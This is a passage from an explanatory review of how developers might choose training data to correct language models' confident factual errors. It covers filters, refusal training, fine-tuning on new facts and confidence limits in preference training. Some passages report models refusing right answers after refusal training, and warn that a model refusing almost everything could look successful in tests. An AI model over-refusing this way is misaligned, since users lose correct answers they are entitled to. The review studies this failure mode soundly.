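The predictions differ most clearly in how corrections fail. Under the first, the share of failed corrections that revert to the original error should rise with the model's original confidence in that error. Under the second, that share should be low and roughly the same at every level of confidence. Which prediction holds could also depend on the amount of later training. A little might make a confident error slightly more likely than its correction again, while a lot might replace both with something else.

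## Choosing honesty training data

Developers can't correct every error a model makes, so they have to choose which ones to address in the training data. That choice depends partly on how easily training fixes an error and how much harm the error would do if left uncorrected. The harm depends on what checks the model's answer goes through before it reaches the user.

A developer can add a confidence filter, which withholds an answer or passes it to a person when the model's confidence is below a set level. The filter stops many low-confidence errors but few confident ones.

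| | Confident errors | Unsure errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before training | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors the filter catches | 0 | 800 |
| Errors that reach users | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share that training fixes | 50% | 70% |
| Harmful errors that training removes | 500 | 140 |

Training fixes 700 of the unsure errors, but the filter would have caught 560 of those anyway, so only 140 would have got through without training. In this example, confident errors are harder to fix, which is the opposite of hypercorrection, but correcting them still prevents more than three times as much harm. They would be the better target as long as training fixed more than 14% of them.

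The result depends on how many of the unsure errors the filter catches. If it caught only 20%, training would remove 560 harmful errors from the unsure group, more than the 500 from the confident group. The example also treats withheld answers as harmless, but correcting them has some value, because a user who needs an answer would benefit if training turned "I don't know" into the right one.

### Whether a better filter would help

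If the filter uses the same confidence measure the developer used to sort the errors, it will miss the confident errors by definition. A different measure might catch some of them.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested several measures on two kinds of error. In the first, a model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training text. In the second, it may write that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, for no reason connected with her. To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the answer and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise.

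In Llama 3 8B, answer probability separated right answers from unassociated errors well (AUROC .86) but was no better than guessing for associated errors (.49). The best probe of the model's internal activity scored .93 for unassociated errors and .69 for associated ones. Only 16% of the errors were associated, but they were concentrated on popular subjects. They made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects, compared with 1% for the least popular. If users mostly ask about popular subjects, they will see these errors more often than the overall figure suggests.

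*The Alignment Paradox* tried five ways of catching confident errors without further training, including sampling ten answers and asking the model to check its work. On one Llama chatbot, none removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors. Telling the model to admit uncertainty removed 5.6% of them, but also removed about a third of its right answers. For now, the assumption that filters miss most confident errors seems realistic.

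### Guesses that post-training made confident

Some confident errors may come from the developer's own training. In September 2026, *The Alignment Paradox* compared five base models with their chatbot versions on 22,267 questions and found that the chatbots made 10 to 35 times as many errors with an answer probability of at least .95. The chatbots also gave more right answers at that level, but only 1.7 to 3.6 times as many.

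Differences in the prompts explain part of the rise. When three chatbots received plain prompts instead of their usual chat format, they still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as their base models. The prompts still didn't quite match, because only the base models' prompt included two worked examples. The paper's tables also give different counts for some of the same models, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

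The rise in confident errors began before preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers. The researchers followed a Llama model whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. Compared with the base model, confident errors were about 4 times as common after fine-tuning on example answers, 10 times as common after preference training, and 14 times as common after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

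Some of these errors may therefore be guesses with inflated confidence rather than firm false associations. The study can't show how many, because it compared totals and did not follow individual answers from the base model to the chatbot.

Sampling the chatbot repeatedly would not resolve this either. When the researchers drew ten more answers to each question, the chatbots consistently repeated the same wrong answer for 68.4% of the confident errors. In Mistral-7B, the right answer ranked below 50th in more than 35% of the confident errors. Correcting one of these errors would be much like teaching a new fact, which the earlier calculation suggests would be slow.

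In other cases, the model does know the right answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then changed the prompt without changing its meaning until the model made mistakes. Across models with seven to nine billion parameters, high-certainty answers made up 9% to 43% of these mistakes. Some existing remedies that worked well on average were disproportionately ineffective on the high-certainty mistakes.

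When a model assigns a probability of .95 to a wrong answer, it may have learned a firm false association, given a guess too high a probability, or failed to produce a correct answer it had learned. Developers may need different training data for each case.

### Four kinds of training

| Training | What it changes | What happens to a confident error if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | The answer | The model gives the right answer |
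| Refusals | Whether the model answers | The model says "I don't know" |
| Predicting accuracy | An estimate of whether the answer is right | The error remains, but a filter can catch it |
| Margin limits | How far preference training can raise confidence | The error remains, with lower confidence |

Right answers are the only one of the four that repairs the error, but training on them can make other answers worse. The best-known evidence dates from 2024, when *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, by Gekhman and colleagues, varied the share of unknown facts in the data used to fine-tune Google's PaLM 2. The researchers counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts using ten different prompts. They then fitted a simple formula to the model's accuracy on other questions:

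accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U.

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model had learned to answer. Learning unknown facts hurt the model about as much as learning to answer with known ones helped it. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, but largely because the model had not yet learned most of the unknown facts, so it is little use to a developer trying to teach them.

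Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one kind of fact at a time. The table shows its accuracy on the same test questions after long training on each kind.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding always right | 40.0% |
| Greedy decoding right with some prompts | 43.2% |
| Right only in some sampled answers | 35.4% |
| Never right | 25.8% |

Corrective fine-tuning draws mainly on the last two rows, because it uses questions the model gets wrong. Training on facts the model got right with some prompts gave the best results on questions outside the training data. Half-known facts may therefore be more useful than the invented example suggests, since the example counts only errors in the training set. But the researchers sorted facts by how often the model answered correctly and did not measure how confident it was in its wrong answers, so the results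 don't show whether correcting confident errors does more harm.

### What causes the damage

One explanation for the harm is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* gives good evidence for another explanation, that new facts interfere with what the model has stored about similar things. The researchers taught a small Qwen model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After a million facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. Both sets should have taught the same habit of answering, so that habit would not by itself explain the difference.

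With 10,000 facts, the damage rose steadily from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the model's internal representations of the invented names became more like those of real cities. The paper explains this with a simplified model of memory in which the chance of forgetting a fact depends on

m / (η × √(S/d)).

Here m is the right answer's margin before training, η is the learning rate, S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the stored fact and each new one, and d is the number of dimensions in the representation. The smaller the result, the more likely the model is to forget the fact. By this reasoning, if we correct errors about Australian cities, the model's least secure right answers about similar cities would be most at risk.

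The paper's main remedy is self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. In an experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Self-distillation reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

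For a confident error, however, the earlier copy's prediction is the error, so the penalty pulls the model back towards it. In the two-answer calculation with the paper's settings, this pull and the pull towards the right answer would balance with the right answer at a probability of about .72 if the error started at .60, and about .63 if it started at .95. Greedy decoding would give the right answer in both cases, but in the second case sampling would still produce the error more than a third of the time. A developer could avoid this by applying the penalty only to ordinary examples, not to corrections.

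### Leaving out what the model doesn't know

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, took the opposite approach and removed unfamiliar facts from the training data. They split each example answer into separate claims, wrote five questions about each factual claim and sampled two answers per question from the base model. They kept a claim if at least two questions produced an answer that agreed with it and no more than two produced one that contradicted it. Another model then rewrote the example without the rejected claims, or as a refusal if too little remained.

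When the researchers asked the resulting Qwen model for 500 short biographies, evidence supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and refusals rose from 4 to 252. In a more controlled comparison, they kept the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied the share of claims that the model knew. Evidence supported 51.8% of the resulting model's claims when it had known all the training claims, 39.5% when it had known half and 39.1% when it had known none. Raising the known share from none to half therefore made almost no difference, although the training answers also differed in how many claims they contained.

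This rule would remove most corrections of confident errors. If a model confidently answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the rule will remove the claim that Canberra is the capital, because it contradicts the model's answers. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning has a similar drawback. A developer could still filter the general training data this way and add chosen corrections separately, but Becker and colleagues did not test that combination.

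### Refusals and predicted accuracy

Refusal training works better on guesses (unassociated errors) than on errors from firm associations (associated errors). Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse 1,000 unassociated errors while keeping 1,000 right answers unchanged. The model then refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% of right answers it wrongly refused. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new ones. As in the earlier refusal experiments, the model was tested only on new questions, so it might have learned to refuse the particular errors it trained on without the test showing it. An inflated guess might respond to refusal training more like an unassociated error, but the experiment did not compare errors before and after post-training.

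Refusals can still prevent many wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which the model didn't know half the answers and replaced those answers with "I don't know". Wrong answers fell from 57% of all test questions to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), researchers often choose which questions a model should learn to refuse based on whether it can answer them correctly, and models trained this way may refuse too much or too little.

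Another option is to train a model to predict its own accuracy. Yax and colleagues did this with ten models, using LoRA and a probe that makes its prediction before the model answers a multiple-choice question. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from .04 for stated confidence to .73 for the trained probe, though some of this improvement may be due to the change of measure.

The probe predicted accuracy closely only on questions similar to its training data. On other questions, it mostly tracked how strongly the model favoured one option. On medical questions from new topics, one model's predictions correlated at .94 with the strength of this preference and at .81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions that it reliably got wrong. In the invented example, such a probe would help the filter catch unsure errors, which the filter already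 catches fairly well, but would miss many of the confident ones.

The probe is most accurate close to its training data, so a developer could train it on topics where confident errors are common. But the developer would already have to know of those errors, or of similar ones, and could then also train the model on the right answers. Self-prediction may be most useful where it is hard to obtain a reliable right answer for every question.

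### Limits on confidence

*The Alignment Paradox* proposes a way to stop preference training from inflating confidence. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), widens the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, measured relative to the model's original probabilities. The push weakens as the gap grows but never quite reaches zero. The researchers changed the loss to

loss = −log σ(min(β × gap, limit)),

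where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale of the gap. Once the scaled gap reaches the limit, widening it no longer reduces the loss, so training on that pair stops pushing. The limit is 3.8 if the original model was certain of its next token, and falls towards 1.4 as its prediction becomes more spread out.

The researchers tested this on a Mistral-7B chatbot that began with 1,615 confident errors. After eight passes through the preference data, it made 2,409 with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the limit, which is 35.3% fewer. The limit mostly prevented new errors, since the final count was only 56 below the starting one. The test was also unusually harsh. After a single pass, the reduction was between 2.4% and 10.8% across four models, and Qwen3-8B, whose margins had not grown much under ordinary DPO, showed no benefit.

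A margin limit is therefore a way to prevent confident errors, but it does little to correct existing ones. It would have to be in place before the confidence rises, and it doesn't affect the rise during the earlier fine-tuning. Where it works, the model may still give a wrong answer, but a filter is more likely to catch it.

Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, apply a related idea to reinforcement learning on maths problems. They multiply the usual penalty for a wrong solution by

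1 + α × log(1 + ratio),

where α sets the strength and the ratio compares the solution's current probability with its probability in the original model (in practice, as an average per token). The method improved results on two maths benchmarks for three models. It targets errors that training has made more probable. An error that was already firm in the original model has a ratio near 1, and gets no more extra penalty than a tentative error whose probability hasn't changed. Whether it would reduce false statements of fact is an open question, since maths offers many routes to a right answer and a factual question usually doesn't.

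### Building the training set

Focusing on confident errors makes sense if a filter already handles most of the errors a model is unsure about, but high confidence alone is a poor basis for choosing a remedy. Xu and colleagues' *Delusions of Large Language Models* found that stated confidence and answer probability identified largely different errors. A developer could compare the base model's answer probabilities with the chatbot's and sample answers to several wordings of each question.

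- If the same wrong answer is probable in both models and under every wording, the error is probably firm, and training on the right answer is the obvious choice.
- If only the chatbot is confident, the answer may be an inflated guess, and a refusal may be safer than a new fact.
- If some wordings produce the right answer, a small amount of training on the right answer may be enough.

There is evidence from language models that these measures differ, but none that sorting errors this way leads to better corrections. Gekhman and colleagues found that sampling with several prompts identified unknown facts better than P(True) did, and that using fewer than ten prompts made the method less accurate.

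Experiments on models also support varying the wording of corrections. O'Neill and colleagues' model retained far more of its earlier facts when they taught each one with varied examples. It would be sensible to include examples that reject the old answer, such as answering "no" when asked whether the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons. Davidson and colleagues' models accepted both old and new answers after training without any examples that rejected the old one. The researchers did not test whether adding such examples solves the problem.

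Experiments on models also support mixing in ordinary data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding even a small number of known facts late in training reduces the errors that new facts cause. The interference results suggest choosing some ordinary examples that resemble the corrections. A developer correcting a model's answer about the capital of Australia might include questions about other countries' capitals and about Sydney that the model already answers correctly.

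The case for repeating corrections over time comes mainly from research on people, who remember an answer better if they practise recalling it after a delay. For a model, it makes more sense to repeat the corrections in each later round of training than at the intervals that suit students. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that such repetition helped their model retain codes it already knew, but they did not test it on corrected errors.

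Model experiments also give a reason for retesting at several points during later training. The developer should use new wordings and ask the model both to produce the answer and to judge the old error. The test should include questions the model answered correctly before any of this training, because otherwise a model that has learned to refuse almost everything could look like a success.
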